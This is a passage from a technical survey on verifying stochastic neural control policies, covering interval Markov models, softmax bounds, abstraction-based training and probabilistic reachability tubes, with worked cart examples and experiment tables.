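Smaller regions reduce this kind of error and narrow the probability ranges. Bacci and Parker's tool splits a region whenever the range for some action is wider than a threshold φ. In a region that covers two very different behaviors, such as braking and accelerating, the range can be nearly 0 to 1, which gives the verifier almost no information.

Because the MILP problems are slow to solve, the tool first evaluates the policy at random points in the region. If the sampled probabilities already differ by more than φ, it splits the region at once. Otherwise, it solves the MILP problems to check whether the full range is narrow enough. The sampling affects only where and when the tool splits regions, so it does not weaken the guarantee.

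To choose a cut, the tool projects the sampled points onto each allowed direction and looks for the position that best separates points where an action is likely from points where it is unlikely. It scores each separation by cross-entropy, a standard measure of how well predicted probabilities match a yes-or-no classification, and cuts along the direction with the best score. A minimum size for each piece keeps the tool from cutting off thin slices without making progress.

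The number of regions depends strongly on φ and on the allowed directions. For a toy policy whose action probability follows a bell curve, lowering φ from 0.3 to 0.1 increased the number of octagons from 111 to 573. For a policy that controls a car's speed, Bacci needed 450 rectangles or 334 octagons to cover part of the state space, but only 25 octagons after tilting their sides to match the boundary between accelerating and not accelerating.

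The probability range of a path of k steps can exceed φᵏ even when every step meets the threshold φ, although Bacci argues that the threshold keeps it below φᵏ. For example, if φ is 0.3 and an action's probability lies between 0.5 and 0.8 at each of two steps, the range at each step is 0.3 wide. The probability of taking the action twice lies between 0.25 and 0.64, a range of 0.39, whereas φ² is 0.09. The range for the path is also wider than the range at each step, so uncertainty about a path can grow at first.

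A threshold on the ranges can also miss the splits that matter most. On the three-command cart, no action's range is wider than about 0.11, so a threshold of 0.33, one of the values Bacci used, would split none of the intervals. Yet splitting the starting interval at the target lowers the failure bound from 7·10⁻⁶ to below 9·10⁻⁷, about twice the true value. The first bound was loose because it combined a position at one end of the interval with a probability from the other end, not because the probability ranges were too wide.

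A tool could instead split the regions that contribute most to the failure bound. Bacci lists a version of this idea as future work. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, do something similar for deterministic policies in random environments. When their abstract model exceeds the allowed failure probability, they extract the paths responsible and check whether the real system can follow them. If it can't, they add a dividing line that rules out the false path and try again. Unlike Bacci and Parker's method, theirs has no fixed time horizon. Using it with a softmax policy would also require checking whether the action probabilities along a path are possible together.

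### Experiments on three control tasks

Bacci tested the method on softmax policies trained with PPO for three small control tasks. This first attempt ran on a four-core PC in about 2021, so its figures are a poor guide to what interval models could achieve with current solvers.

In the first task, a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing, and the policy decides at each step whether to hit it. The ball starts at a height between 5 and 9 with a speed between −1 and 1. The table gives the bound on the probability that the ball stops bouncing within 20 steps, with φ = 0.1 throughout:

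| Regions | Merging | Number of polyhedra | Failure bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | yes | 1,727 | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Octagons | yes | 2,489 | 0.0 | 33 min |
| Rectangles | no | 18,890 | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Octagons | no | 13,437 | 0.0 | 111 min |

The difference between 0.63 and 0 is mostly due to merging, since rectangles gave 0.006 without it. Bacci found that some rectangles were very large and absorbed most of the other regions the ball visited. When one of these rectangles touched the unsafe states, the failure bound rose for everything merged into it. The refinement did not change the large rectangles because their probability ranges were already below φ, as the policy behaved almost uniformly within them.

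The octagons' result may not depend on the policy. A softmax gives every action a positive probability, so a failure bound of exactly 0 means that no sequence of paddle actions leads to a failed region within 20 steps. Unless the table rounds a small positive number to zero, a support analysis with the same octagons would have proved this without any probabilities.

The second task, adaptive cruise control, is more informative because every bound is positive. The policy has two actions and has to keep a safe distance from the car ahead for 7 steps. "Custom" refers to octagons with sides tilted to match the policy:

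| Regions | φ | Bound with merging | Time | Bound without merging | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | 0.62 | 29 min | 0.17 | 64 min |
| Octagons | 0.5 | 0.12 | 30 min | 0.12 | 52 min |
| Custom | 0.5 | 0.53 | 34 min | 0.16 | 48 min |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | 0.084 | 85 min | 0.040 | 176 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | 0.078 | 60 min | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Custom | 0.33 | 0.47 | 70 min | 0.038 | 113 min |

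If the method is sound, all twelve numbers are upper bounds on the same failure probability. The true value is then at most 0.031, and the highest bound, 0.62, is at least 20 times too high.

The comparison also helps to separate two sources of inflation in the bound. The first is regions that contain states the system can't be in, a problem that merging makes worse. For rectangles with φ = 0.5, turning merging off lowers the bound from 0.62 to 0.17. The second is probability ranges that are too wide, which a lower φ narrows. Without merging, reducing φ from 0.5 to 0.33 lowers the rectangles' bound from 0.17 to 0.040. The separation is not perfect, since a smaller φ also produces smaller regions, but both effects are large in this case, at a factor of about four each.

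The custom octagons show how the two can conflict. They cover the state space with few pieces because each piece follows the policy's behavior closely, which keeps the probability ranges narrow. But the pieces are large, so with merging they absorb many smaller regions, much as the rectangles did in the ball task, and the bound stays at 0.47 even with the smaller φ. Without merging, the octagons do about as well as the other shapes and take the least time.

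The third task was to balance an inverted pendulum with three actions: push left, push right or do nothing. With rectangles and φ = 0.5, the tool computed an upper bound of 0.057 on the probability of failure within 6 steps. Merging reduced the number of polyhedra from 5,436 to 1,494 without changing the bound, probably because the regions were already small. The runs with and without merging both took about 70 minutes. Every attempt at 7 steps, and every attempt with octagons, reached the three-hour time limit.

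Six or seven steps is a very short horizon for a controller that may act many times a second. Each step multiplies the number of regions by the number of actions and again by the number of pieces after splitting, and each piece needs its own set of MILP problems. The networks also have to be small, because each ReLU unit adds an on/off variable to every problem. Gross and Spieker criticize the approach for not scaling well to policies with many layers and neurons. A 2025 method reportedly gives tighter bounds without bounding the softmax over regions.

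Interval models themselves are not limited to softmax policies, and with Gaussian noise the ranges would cover the probability of landing in each region.

### Where convex softmax bounds would help

The ranges in an IMDP are constants that give the lowest and highest probability of each action in a region, without recording which states produce them. Wei and colleagues derived bounds that vary with the logits, so a verifier can keep the connection between states and probabilities. Their lower bounds on the softmax are convex functions of the logits and their upper bounds are concave, so an optimizer can search for the worst case over a whole region without getting stuck in a local optimum.

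With two actions, the probability of the first depends only on the difference between their logits. If that difference ranges from −2 to 2, the constant bounds are 0.12 and 0.88. At a difference of 0, where the true probability is 0.5, the best of Wei and colleagues' convex bounds are 0.32 and 0.67.

A convex bound would not have improved the results for the ball or the cruise control, however, because both policies have only two actions. Within one region, the worst case for a value-iteration step is therefore the highest or lowest probability of one action, which occurs at the largest or smallest logit difference. An MILP solver can find that difference exactly.

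With three or more actions, as in the pendulum task, the worst case depends on several probabilities, and the extremes of their separate ranges may not all occur at the same state. A verifier could instead maximize the weighted sum Σ_a π(a | x)·V_a directly over the region, where V_a is the failure bound after action a. It would replace each probability with its concave upper bound and the network with a convex approximation. Wei and colleagues solved similar problems for image classifiers but did not try this on control policies.

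Their experiments tested the new bounds on an ensemble of five networks that recognize handwritten digits. The task was to bound how far a small change to the image could worsen the predicted probabilities. At the largest change they tested, the new bounds lowered the worst-case score from 0.726 to 0.690, where lower is better. The average time rose from 11 to 92 seconds per image, although they used a general-purpose solver and did not optimize for speed. Taking 92 seconds per region would probably be too slow for a tool that has to handle thousands of regions.

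Replacing the curved bounds with their tangents takes less computation and gives linear bounds, which fast tools can pass through a network layer by layer. On one network with attention layers, which contain a softmax, this raised the share of images that Wei and colleagues could certify from 30% to 72%. They also found that when the probability being bounded is small, the older linear upper bounds can be worse than the constant ones by a factor of ten or more. This would be a serious weakness for a control policy, because a well-trained policy usually gives dangerous actions a low probability.

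*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) makes a different improvement possible by showing how to find the exact maximum or minimum of a weighted sum of softmax probabilities when each logit has its own range. The paper develops the method for attention layers, but a value-iteration step computes a sum of the same form, with the failure bounds V_a as weights.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi first observe that if all logits but one are fixed, the weighted sum is monotonic in the remaining one. The optimum must therefore have every logit at one end of its range. This leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K actions, but they prove that only K + 1 of them can be optimal. To find the maximum, one sorts the actions by weight, sets the logits of the m highest-weighted actions to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits, and tries every m from 0 to K.

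In the earlier example, the actions lead to failure bounds of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The four candidates give 0.076, 0.133, 0.124 and 0.076, so the exact maximum over the logit ranges is 0.133. The IMDP step gave 0.147 because it combined the first action's lowest probability, which requires a second logit of 1, with the third action's highest probability, which requires a second logit of 0.

| Information used in the step | Failure bound |
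|---|---|
| Separate probability range for each action | 0.147 |
| Separate range for each logit, solved exactly | 0.133 |
| Exact differences between logits | 0.076 |

In Rezazadeh and Davoodi's tests on randomly generated attention problems, their calculation gave tighter bounds than Wei and colleagues' convex bounds at every size from 4 to 128 inputs and ran 3 to 24 times faster. It needs only a sort and a few running sums, so using it in value iteration would add very little computation compared with solving the MILP problems. The tool would have to store the logit ranges for each region instead of the probability ranges, so the model would no longer be a standard IMDP.

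Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better using only the separate logit ranges. Closing the remaining gap in the example, from 0.133 to 0.076, requires information about how the logits vary together.

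## Avoiding softmax bounds over regions: abstract training and finite-state model checking

Bacci and Parker's tool works with probability ranges because a softmax policy's logits vary within each region. If every state in a region had the same logits, the verifier could run the network once for that region, apply the softmax and use the exact probabilities. A designer can ensure this by training the policy on a grid, so that the network receives the same input for every state in a cell. In an environment with finitely many states, the verifier can evaluate the policy in each state.

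### Training on grid cells

Abstract training divides the state space into cells before training starts. In *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues), the network receives the lower and upper limits of the state's cell in each dimension instead of the state itself, so a system with two state variables needs four inputs. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) achieves the same effect by adding a layer with fixed weights before the first hidden layer. Standard training algorithms work with either design.

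The verifier can then treat the network as a black box, because one query gives the action for a whole cell. It only has to enclose the plant's motion, since a policy that is constant on each cell adds no error from approximating the network. With an ordinary network, that error can be large. In a small example from Tian and colleagues, POLAR's error interval for the network was ±0.98 at the third step and ±4.47 at the fourth.

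Network size also has little effect on verification time. On a task where a car has to climb a hill, Jin and colleagues enlarged the two hidden layers from 16 to 200 units, and verification time rose from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds. To prove the same property for conventionally trained networks of the same sizes, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 took 45.5 seconds for the smaller network and 3,709 seconds for the larger one.

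Policies trained on cells seem to perform about as well as those trained the ordinary way. Across ten networks for six control tasks, their average reward was slightly higher in four cases, equal in four and slightly lower in two. But these tasks have few state variables. A grid with 20 cells per variable has 400 cells in two dimensions and 64 million in six. A tool has to visit only the cells the system can reach, but Zhang's *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* still lists high-dimensional systems among the open problems.

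The main drawback is retraining. When a property fails, Jin and colleagues' tool splits the cells where it failed and trains the policy again. It doesn't check whether the failure could occur in the real system, so false alarms cause some of the retraining.

One could avoid retraining an existing policy by rounding each state to the midpoint of its cell before passing it to the network. The resulting controller is also constant on each cell. However, the proof would cover only the controller with rounding, so the deployed system would have to round states too, which might make it perform worse.

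### From cells to a probabilistic model

Jin and colleagues used deterministic policies and left probabilistic ones to future work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address probabilistic policies in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*. They divide the continuous state space into a finite number of "decision units" and train the policy on these. For any set of states within one unit, a single query to the network gives the exact probability of every action.

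Yang and colleagues then build a Markov decision process from these probabilities and use a probabilistic model checker to compute two types of upper bound on the failure probability. The method limits the number of abstract states by reusing existing ones according to their decision units. Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer horizons, with less computation, than the previous best method, presumably Bacci and Parker's. Part of this gain may come from the policy, since one trained on cells is easier to analyze than one trained in the usual way.

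Although the action probabilities are exact, the model is still a decision process, so the verifier must find the worst case. After an action, states from one cell may end up in several cells, and the policy's probabilities don't determine how many go to each. The verifier therefore assumes they all reach the most dangerous cell. This assumption is the main remaining source of inflation, along with any error in enclosing a nonlinear plant's motion.

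### The cart on two grids

The three-command cart shows how large this inflation can be. If we divide the safe region into 20 cells of width 0.1 and have the policy use the probabilities at each cell's midpoint throughout that cell, command 1 has a probability of 0.31 between 0 and 0.1, and 0.36 between −0.1 and 0. Ignoring end points, each command either leaves a cell in place or shifts it exactly onto a neighboring one. No worst case has to be chosen, so the model is a Markov chain with known transition probabilities. It gives a failure probability of about 2·10⁻⁷ over 20 steps, which is the true value for this policy, compared with the interval model's bound of 7·10⁻⁶ for the original policy.

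If the cells are instead 0.2 wide, with boundaries at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, the command 1 shifts the cell between 0 and 0.2 to the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, which overlaps two cells. A tool that records only which cells the interval overlaps must allow for the cart being in the right-hand one. It must likewise allow for the command −1 leaving the cart in its old cell. Five commands of 1 among the 20 then count as a possible failure, whatever the other 15 are, and the bound rises to 0.078. The true failure probability is still about 2·10⁻⁷, so the bound is several hundred thousand times too high.

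Such a model can overestimate the motion by up to one cell width at every step. Smaller cells reduce the error, but the model needs more of them. The tool could also keep the exact interval from 0.1 to 0.3 and cut it at 0.2, which would eliminate the error for the cart. For most plants, though, the number of pieces would grow quickly. Tian and colleagues limit this growth by merging adjacent intervals, such as 0 to 1 and 1 to 2.

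Reusing abstract states probably causes some inflation in Yang and colleagues' method too. But if the method merges regions only within a decision unit, it avoids the very large merged regions of Bacci's experiments.

### Environments with finitely many states

Gross and Spieker need no grid because their games already have finitely many states. Their tool starts from the initial state, asks the policy for its action probabilities and follows every action whose probability is above zero. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The probability of moving from state s to state s' is

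P(s' | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s' | s, a)

where P(s' | s, a) is the environment's own probability of reaching s' after action a. In their example, an agent at position A goes up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Going up leads to C with probability 0.8, and going down leads there with probability 0.4. The agent therefore moves from A to C with probability 0.3·0.8 + 0.7·0.4 = 0.52.

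The result is a Markov chain, which they pass to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The computed probability is not inflated by softmax ranges or overlapping cells. The method works for a network of any size. The Crazy Climber policy had two layers of 1,024 neurons, which would require about 2,000 binary variables in every optimization problem in Bacci and Parker's method, assuming ReLU units.

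Their two baselines, the most-probable-action model and the model without a policy, differ from this chain in their number of transitions and especially in the time they take:

| Game and event | Transitions: most probable action | Transitions: sampled | Transitions: no policy | Time: most probable action | Time: sampled | Time: no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, reaching the goal | 340 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 2.5 s | 11 s | 0.06 s |
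| Freeway, going back from the middle | 36 | 1,120 | 1,552 | 0.5 s | 6 s | 0.07 s |
| Crazy Climber, ever colliding | 32,768 | 270,336 | 385,024 | 146 s | 1,313 s | 0.4 s |
| Avoidance, colliding within 100 steps | 8,698 | 892,165 | 1,529,185 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s | 2.0 s |

Nearly all of this time went into building the model, not into Storm's own computation. The slow part is probably querying the network state by state, since the no-policy models are the largest but took at most two seconds. Better engineering, such as querying the network for many states at once, might therefore make building the model much faster.

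The restriction to finite environments is harder to remove. An engineer could round a continuous plant's states to a grid and apply the same method, but the resulting chain would describe only the rounded plant. A proof about the real plant has to account for every cell that a successor region overlaps, which again requires worst-case choices, as with the cart's wider grid.

### Dropping rare actions

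Because these models are large, an analyst could truncate the softmax much like Gaussian tails, by dropping every action whose probability is below a threshold and adding the dropped probability to the failure bound at each step. The proof is the same as for the Gaussian.

In the earlier example of two actions with a logit gap of 10, dropping the bad one over 20 steps adds 0.0009 to the bound, just within a budget of 0.001. The analysis then has to follow one action sequence instead of 2²⁰ (about a million). If that sequence is safe from every starting state, the failure probability is at most 0.0009.

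The required gap grows slowly with the number of steps, T. With two actions and a tail budget of δ, a gap of ln(T/δ) is enough, which is 9.9 for the 20 steps here and 13.8 for 1,000 steps. Many policies have smaller gaps, however. On the original three-command cart, every command has a probability of at least 0.039 throughout the safe region, so none can be dropped within a budget of 0.00005 per step.

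A finite-state model allows a tighter bound on the error from dropping unlikely actions. The tool can treat a dropped action as an immediate failure in the state where it occurs, instead of adding the largest dropped probability at every step. Suppose an action with probability 0.01 is dropped only in some unusual states, and the system is in one of them with probability at most 0.001 at each step. Over 20 steps, adding the largest dropped probability gives an error bound of 0.2, while weighting by the probability of being in those states gives at most 0.0002. The threshold for dropping actions is easy to apply to a finite environment or a policy trained on cells, because the exact action probabilities are known. For an ordinary policy on a continuous region, the verifier would need an upper bound on the dropped probability over the whole region.

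No published verifier for softmax policies appears to drop unlikely actions and add their probability to the bound. Gross and Spieker keep every action with a positive probability. Their most-probable-action baseline drops all the others without accounting for their probability, which is why it misses the collisions in Crazy Climber. Adding the dropped probability to the bound would correct this, but the bound would be no better than 1, because the property has no time limit and the dropped probability keeps accumulating. In Avoidance, the most-probable-action model took about 1/900 of the time the sampled one did. How much of that saving would remain depends on how strongly the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions.

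### Verification without a time limit

The method of Vinzent and colleagues for deterministic policies searches a finite abstract model for the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, rather than working backward from a finite horizon. That probability can be below 1 only if the system can reach states from which it can no longer fail, for example by finishing its task, which the cart never does.

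When this probability exceeds the allowed limit, the tool collects and checks the failing paths, starting with the most probable. It can add the probabilities of two paths only if both can begin in the same real state. Otherwise, no single starting state has a failure probability equal to the sum.

The tool counts the full probability of paths it has not yet examined, which is the same precaution as counting the probability of dropped actions. Suppose the limit is 0.30 and the abstract failure probability is 0.45. The paths collected so far have a total probability of 0.35, and those that can share a starting state have 0.22. The unexamined paths could add the remaining 0.10, bringing the total to 0.32, which is above the limit, so the tool can't yet dismiss the alarm. If the paths that share a starting state had only 0.15, the total would be at most 0.25, and the tool would refine its abstraction.

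Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on 32 combinations of planning problems and policies, with a limit of 12 hours each. In 16 of them, it narrowed the failure probability to a range no wider than 0.05. For one policy that stacks four blocks, the range was 0.37 to 0.41 after 18 seconds. A larger network for the same task needed about two hours to reach a range of 0.17 to 0.19. On all four transport problems, the range was still 0.1 to 1 when time or memory ran out.

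They also translated the networks into the input languages of five general-purpose model checkers, including Storm. Storm finished one of the 32 cases, and the other four checkers finished none. Storm took 180 seconds on that case, while their own tool took less than 80. Gross and Spieker had more success with Storm because they ran the network separately and gave Storm only the resulting probabilities, but their games were small enough to list every reachable state.

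Using this method for a softmax policy would require treating the choice of action as part of the environment's randomness. Vinzent and colleagues' models give each outcome of an action a fixed probability, whereas softmax probabilities normally vary with the state. A policy trained on cells would fit these models, since its probabilities are fixed within each cell. The method would also have to handle continuous states, because it currently requires bounded integer state variables. That restriction also guarantees that the refinement eventually ends.

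## Probabilistic tubes: bounding the accumulated noise instead of each action

The independent noise values of a Gaussian policy partly cancel over a run, so they move the system much less than they would if the largest ones all pushed in the same direction. Cutting off each noise value separately ignores this cancellation, which is why the cart with σ = 0.5 got a radius of 1.79 at step 20. A probabilistic tube bounds the accumulated effect instead. An ordinary reachability tool first computes where the system can go without noise. A separate calculation then bounds the distance between the noisy and noise-free systems, and this bound holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

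### The cart from its exact distribution

Suppose a noisy cart and a noise-free cart start at the same point. If we ignore the motor's limits, the gap between them changes from g to 0.9g + 0.1σε at each step. So the gap is Gaussian, with mean 0 and the standard deviation we calculated earlier for the cart's position.

A budget of 0.001 over 20 steps leaves 0.00005 per step, which again corresponds to 4.06 standard deviations. This time, however, the multiplier applies to the accumulated noise, not to each action. Adding the noise-free interval gives a radius after t steps of

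r_t = 0.1·0.9ᵗ + 4.06·0.1σ·√((1 − 0.81ᵗ)/0.19)

At step 20 this is 0.10 for σ = 0.1 and 0.47 for σ = 0.5. The noisier cart's tube is widest around step 15, at 0.48, so both carts are safe. For σ = 0.5, the multiplier could rise to about 8.7 before the tube touched the unsafe region, and the bound on the failure probability would then fall to about 8·10⁻¹⁷. Cutting off each noise value gave a bound of 0.39 at best.

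The improvement comes from adding squares instead of lengths. If a new push has mean 0 and is independent of the gap so far, on average it pushes neither along the gap nor against it, so the average squared gap grows only by the push's average square.

### Sub-Gaussian noise and nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system the gap is generally not Gaussian, even if the noise is. Its average need not be zero either, because the average of the noisy paths can differ from the noise-free path. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, derived a bound that still works in this case. They consider systems of the form

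X_{t+1} = f(X_t) + w_t

with independent noise w_t, and compare them with the noise-free system x_{t+1} = f(x_t) from the same starting point. (Their f may also take a bounded input, which is the same in both systems.)

The noise has to be sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. Formally, w has mean 0, and for every direction ℓ of length 1 and every number λ

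E[exp(λ·⟨ℓ, w⟩)] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2)

where ⟨ℓ, w⟩ is the component of w in direction ℓ and s² is called the variance proxy. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the two sides are equal and s² is that variance. Uniform noise and all other bounded noise with mean 0 also qualify.

The function f must have a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that one step never multiplies the distance between two states by more than L. For a state with n components, the gap at step t then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

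‖X_t − x_t‖ ≤ s·√((1 − L²ᵗ)/(1 − L²))·√(c₁n + c₂·log(1/δ))

If L is 1, the fraction under the first root becomes t. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on a parameter the analyst can choose freely. In an improved version from 2025, c₁ = −log(1 − a²)/a² and c₂ = 2/a², for any a between 0 and 1.

The proof tracks the average of exp(λ·⟨ℓ, X_t − x_t⟩) over all directions ℓ. This average depends only on the length of the gap X_t − x_t and increases with it. If L is 1, applying f to both states can't lengthen the gap, so it can't increase the average. The noise then multiplies the average's expected value by at most exp(λ²s²/2) per step. After t steps, the expected value is at most exp(λ²s²t/2), the same as for a Gaussian with variance s²t, and a standard tail bound completes the proof. Rescaling the state at each step reduces other values of L to this case.

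The radius of the new bound grows only like √(log(1/δ)) as δ shrinks. An older approach, which bounds only the average squared gap and applies Markov's inequality, gives a radius proportional to √(1/δ). For the cart, with δ = 0.00005 per step, the older radius would be 141 standard deviations, while the new one is 4.9 with the best a. In one dimension, a simpler choice of constants (c₁ = 2·log 2 and c₂ = 2) reduces this to 4.6, compared with 4.06 for the exact Gaussian. The cart's radii would then be 0.12 and 0.54, which are still safe.

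The radius grows roughly as √n, where n is the number of state variables. For six state variables, 1,000 steps and a total failure probability of 0.001, the multiplier is about 6.8, while Gaussian noise that is equally strong in all six directions would need 6.19. Action noise is rarely equally strong in all directions, because a motor usually acts on only a few velocities, but a ball-shaped bound allows the same deviation in every direction. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (Ao, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number s² with a matrix that describes the noise in each direction, but only for linear systems.

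### Covering every step at once

The bound above holds at one chosen time, but a safety proof requires it to hold at every step. The simplest way to get this is to replace δ with δ/T and add up the T failure probabilities. This is again a union bound, but over the gaps instead of the noise values. For the cart, it raises the multiplier from 3.29 to 4.06, which makes the noise part of the radius 23% larger.

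*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) avoids a union bound by using a martingale inequality to bound the largest rescaled gap over the whole run. If L is 1, the radius for the whole run equals the bound for the last step alone. With one state variable, 1,000 steps and δ = 0.001, it is about 28% smaller than the union bound's radius at the last step. The argument also works in continuous time, where a union bound over infinitely many instants would be useless.

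If the system corrects itself, though, the martingale tube is far too wide early in the run. For the cart with σ = 0.5, its radius would be 0.46 at step 20 but 3.4 at step 1. These figures include a factor of 1/L that is missing from the printed formula for discrete time. Without it, the formula is slightly too large when L is above 1 and invalid when L is below 1. For systems that correct themselves, Liu and colleagues split the run into short windows and take a union bound over the windows. In their examples, the best window was a single step for L = 0.99 and 19 steps for L = 0.9999, so the plain union bound is close to the best choice for a system like the cart.

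### Set erosion

Once the analyst has a radius for every step, they can either enlarge the noise-free reachable set by that radius or, equivalently, shrink the safe set by it and verify the noise-free system against the smaller set. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024) call the second method set erosion in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*. If the noise-free system always stays in the shrunken set, the noisy system stays in the original safe set with probability at least 1 − δ.

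For the cart with σ = 0.5, the safe range of ±1 shrinks to ±0.54 at step 20, when the noise-free cart is within ±0.012. In a space with obstacles, erosion makes the obstacles larger. Any method for deterministic systems can then check the noise-free system against the eroded safe set. If the tube's radius is too large, nothing remains of the safe set and this approach gives no answer.

Their simplest test was a system much like the cart, x' = 0.99x + w, where w has a variance of 0.001. For 100 steps and δ = 0.001, their formula gives a gap of at most 1.03, while bounding each noise value separately gives 9.9. They also verified a simulated vehicle that steers around three obstacles, with δ = 0.0001. The tool FOSSIL found a barrier certificate, a function that proves the noise-free vehicle never leaves the shrunken safe set. None of 20,000 simulated noisy runs hit an obstacle. This is a fairly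 weak check, because the guarantee would allow about two collisions in that many runs.

The gain over Markov's inequality was clearest on a chain of three masses connected by springs. The controller used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first part of the plan. With the older radius, the planner found no feasible plan for any δ below 0.04, but with the 2025 radius it worked at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs met the safety limits. The 2025 paper gives the tunable constant as 1/16 in its experiments, but with that value its formula would make the radius more than ten times larger. The value probably comes from the earlier formula, where a small constant gives a tight bound.

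In another test, Liu and colleagues computed reachable sets for a small fixed-wing aircraft over 200 steps with δ = 0.0001, and all 2,000 simulated flights stayed inside them. But they estimated the Lipschitz constants from simulations, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024) introduced the approach for continuous-time systems in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, where they computed bounds for an inverted pendulum with δ = 0.001.

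The controllers in these experiments are all hand-designed feedback laws or MPC, not neural networks, and the noise comes from the environment rather than the policy.

### Action noise and the Lipschitz constant

The method applies directly to Gaussian action noise if the action enters the plant linearly and σ is constant. In the step equation x' = x + (F(x) + B·u)·δ, where δ is the time step, the policy's mean action becomes part of f and the noise becomes w = δ·B·σ·ε. Its variance proxy is (δσ‖B‖)², where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector. For the cart, this gives s = 0.1σ.

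The harder part is L, which now depends on the network. Multiplying the largest possible stretch of each layer gives a valid Lipschitz constant for the mean action, but often a very large one. Combining it with the plant's constant also loses the information that the policy pushes the system back toward its target. Treated this way, the cart has L = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 instead of 0.9. A policy whose constant is 10 would give L = 2. The bound on the gap at step 20 depends strongly on this number:

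| L | Gap at step 20, σ = 0.1 | Gap at step 20, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.03 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 3.34 |
| 2 | 28,000 | 139,000 |

A verifier should therefore bound the derivative of the whole closed loop, including the policy. The bound only needs to hold in a region that contains the tube. This follows from comparing the real system with a hypothetical one that has the same dynamics inside the region and satisfies the bound everywhere. Given the same initial state and noise, the two systems follow the same trajectory until they leave the region, and the tube guarantees that they stay inside it with probability 1 − δ.

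Changing how the analysis measures distance can also help. In Jafarpour and colleagues' pendulum, a distance that weights angle and speed differently shrinks steadily over time. *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) allows both the weights and the rate of shrinking to change during the run. A policy that switches abruptly between full thrust in opposite directions may still have a large constant near the switch, whatever the weights.

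*Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) leaves the controller out of L by applying the action computed for the noisy system to the noise-free one as well, so that the action cancels in their difference. For the cart this gives L = 1, which is not enough for σ = 0.5. The noise-free path also becomes random, since its actions now depend on the noisy state. This is workable in MPC, which checks the path again at every step, but not in a proof made before deployment.

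### Clipped actions

Clipping makes the noise asymmetric. If the mean action is 1, σ is 0.5 and the motor's range is ±1, the motor cuts off every upward deviation, and the average executed action is 0.80. The noise around the command 1 then has mean −0.20, but the theorem requires mean 0.

None of these papers covers clipped policies, but the fix is fairly simple. The noise-free system should use the average executed action, m(x) = E[clip(μ(x) + σε)], instead of the clipped mean. By a standard result, applying a function with a slope of at most 1 to a Gaussian variable with variance σ² gives a variable that is sub-Gaussian around its own average, with a variance proxy of at most σ². Clipping and tanh both meet this slope condition, so the fix works for either.

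For the cart with σ = 0.5, clipping weakens the average correction far from the target. Within 0.61 of the target, the closed loop has L = 0.922 instead of 0.9. The general bound then gives a radius of about 0.60 at step 20, so the tube stays inside the region where this L holds, and the cart is safe with its motor limits included. Cutting off each noise value before clipping gave a radius of 1.70.

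### Noise that depends on the state

If σ varies with the state, the gap bound still holds with the largest σ the system can encounter, but one very noisy state can then determine s for the whole run. As with L, the maximum only needs to cover states inside the tube. For example, the cart with σ(x) = 0.1 + 0.4|x| had a reach tube that touched the unsafe region at step 14 when the analysis cut off each noise value. If the cart stays within 0.23 of the target, σ is at most 0.192. With this value, the general bound implies that the cart does stay within 0.23 for all 20 steps with probability 0.999, which justifies the assumption.

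This approach becomes loose if σ changes a lot within the tube. It also fails if the tube keeps growing as the analyst raises the assumed σ. A method that tracks how noise scales with the state could do better, and Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*, developed one for linear systems. Their system is

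x_{k+1} = A(ξ_k)·x_k + w_k

where the matrix A depends on a random ξ_k that must stay within a bounded set, while w_k can be unbounded. Gaussian noise that grows in proportion to the state doesn't qualify, because its multiplier is unbounded. The analyst would have to cut off that multiplier's tails and charge them to the failure probability, but could leave the additive noise alone.

Moussa and colleagues give two bounds. The sub-Gaussian bound assumes the worst ξ at every step. The sub-exponential bound averages over ξ, which can give a smaller variance proxy, but its condition on E[exp(…)] holds only for a limited range of λ. Noise that meets only this weaker condition can have heavier tails, so for very small δ the margin grows like log(1/δ) instead of √(log(1/δ)).

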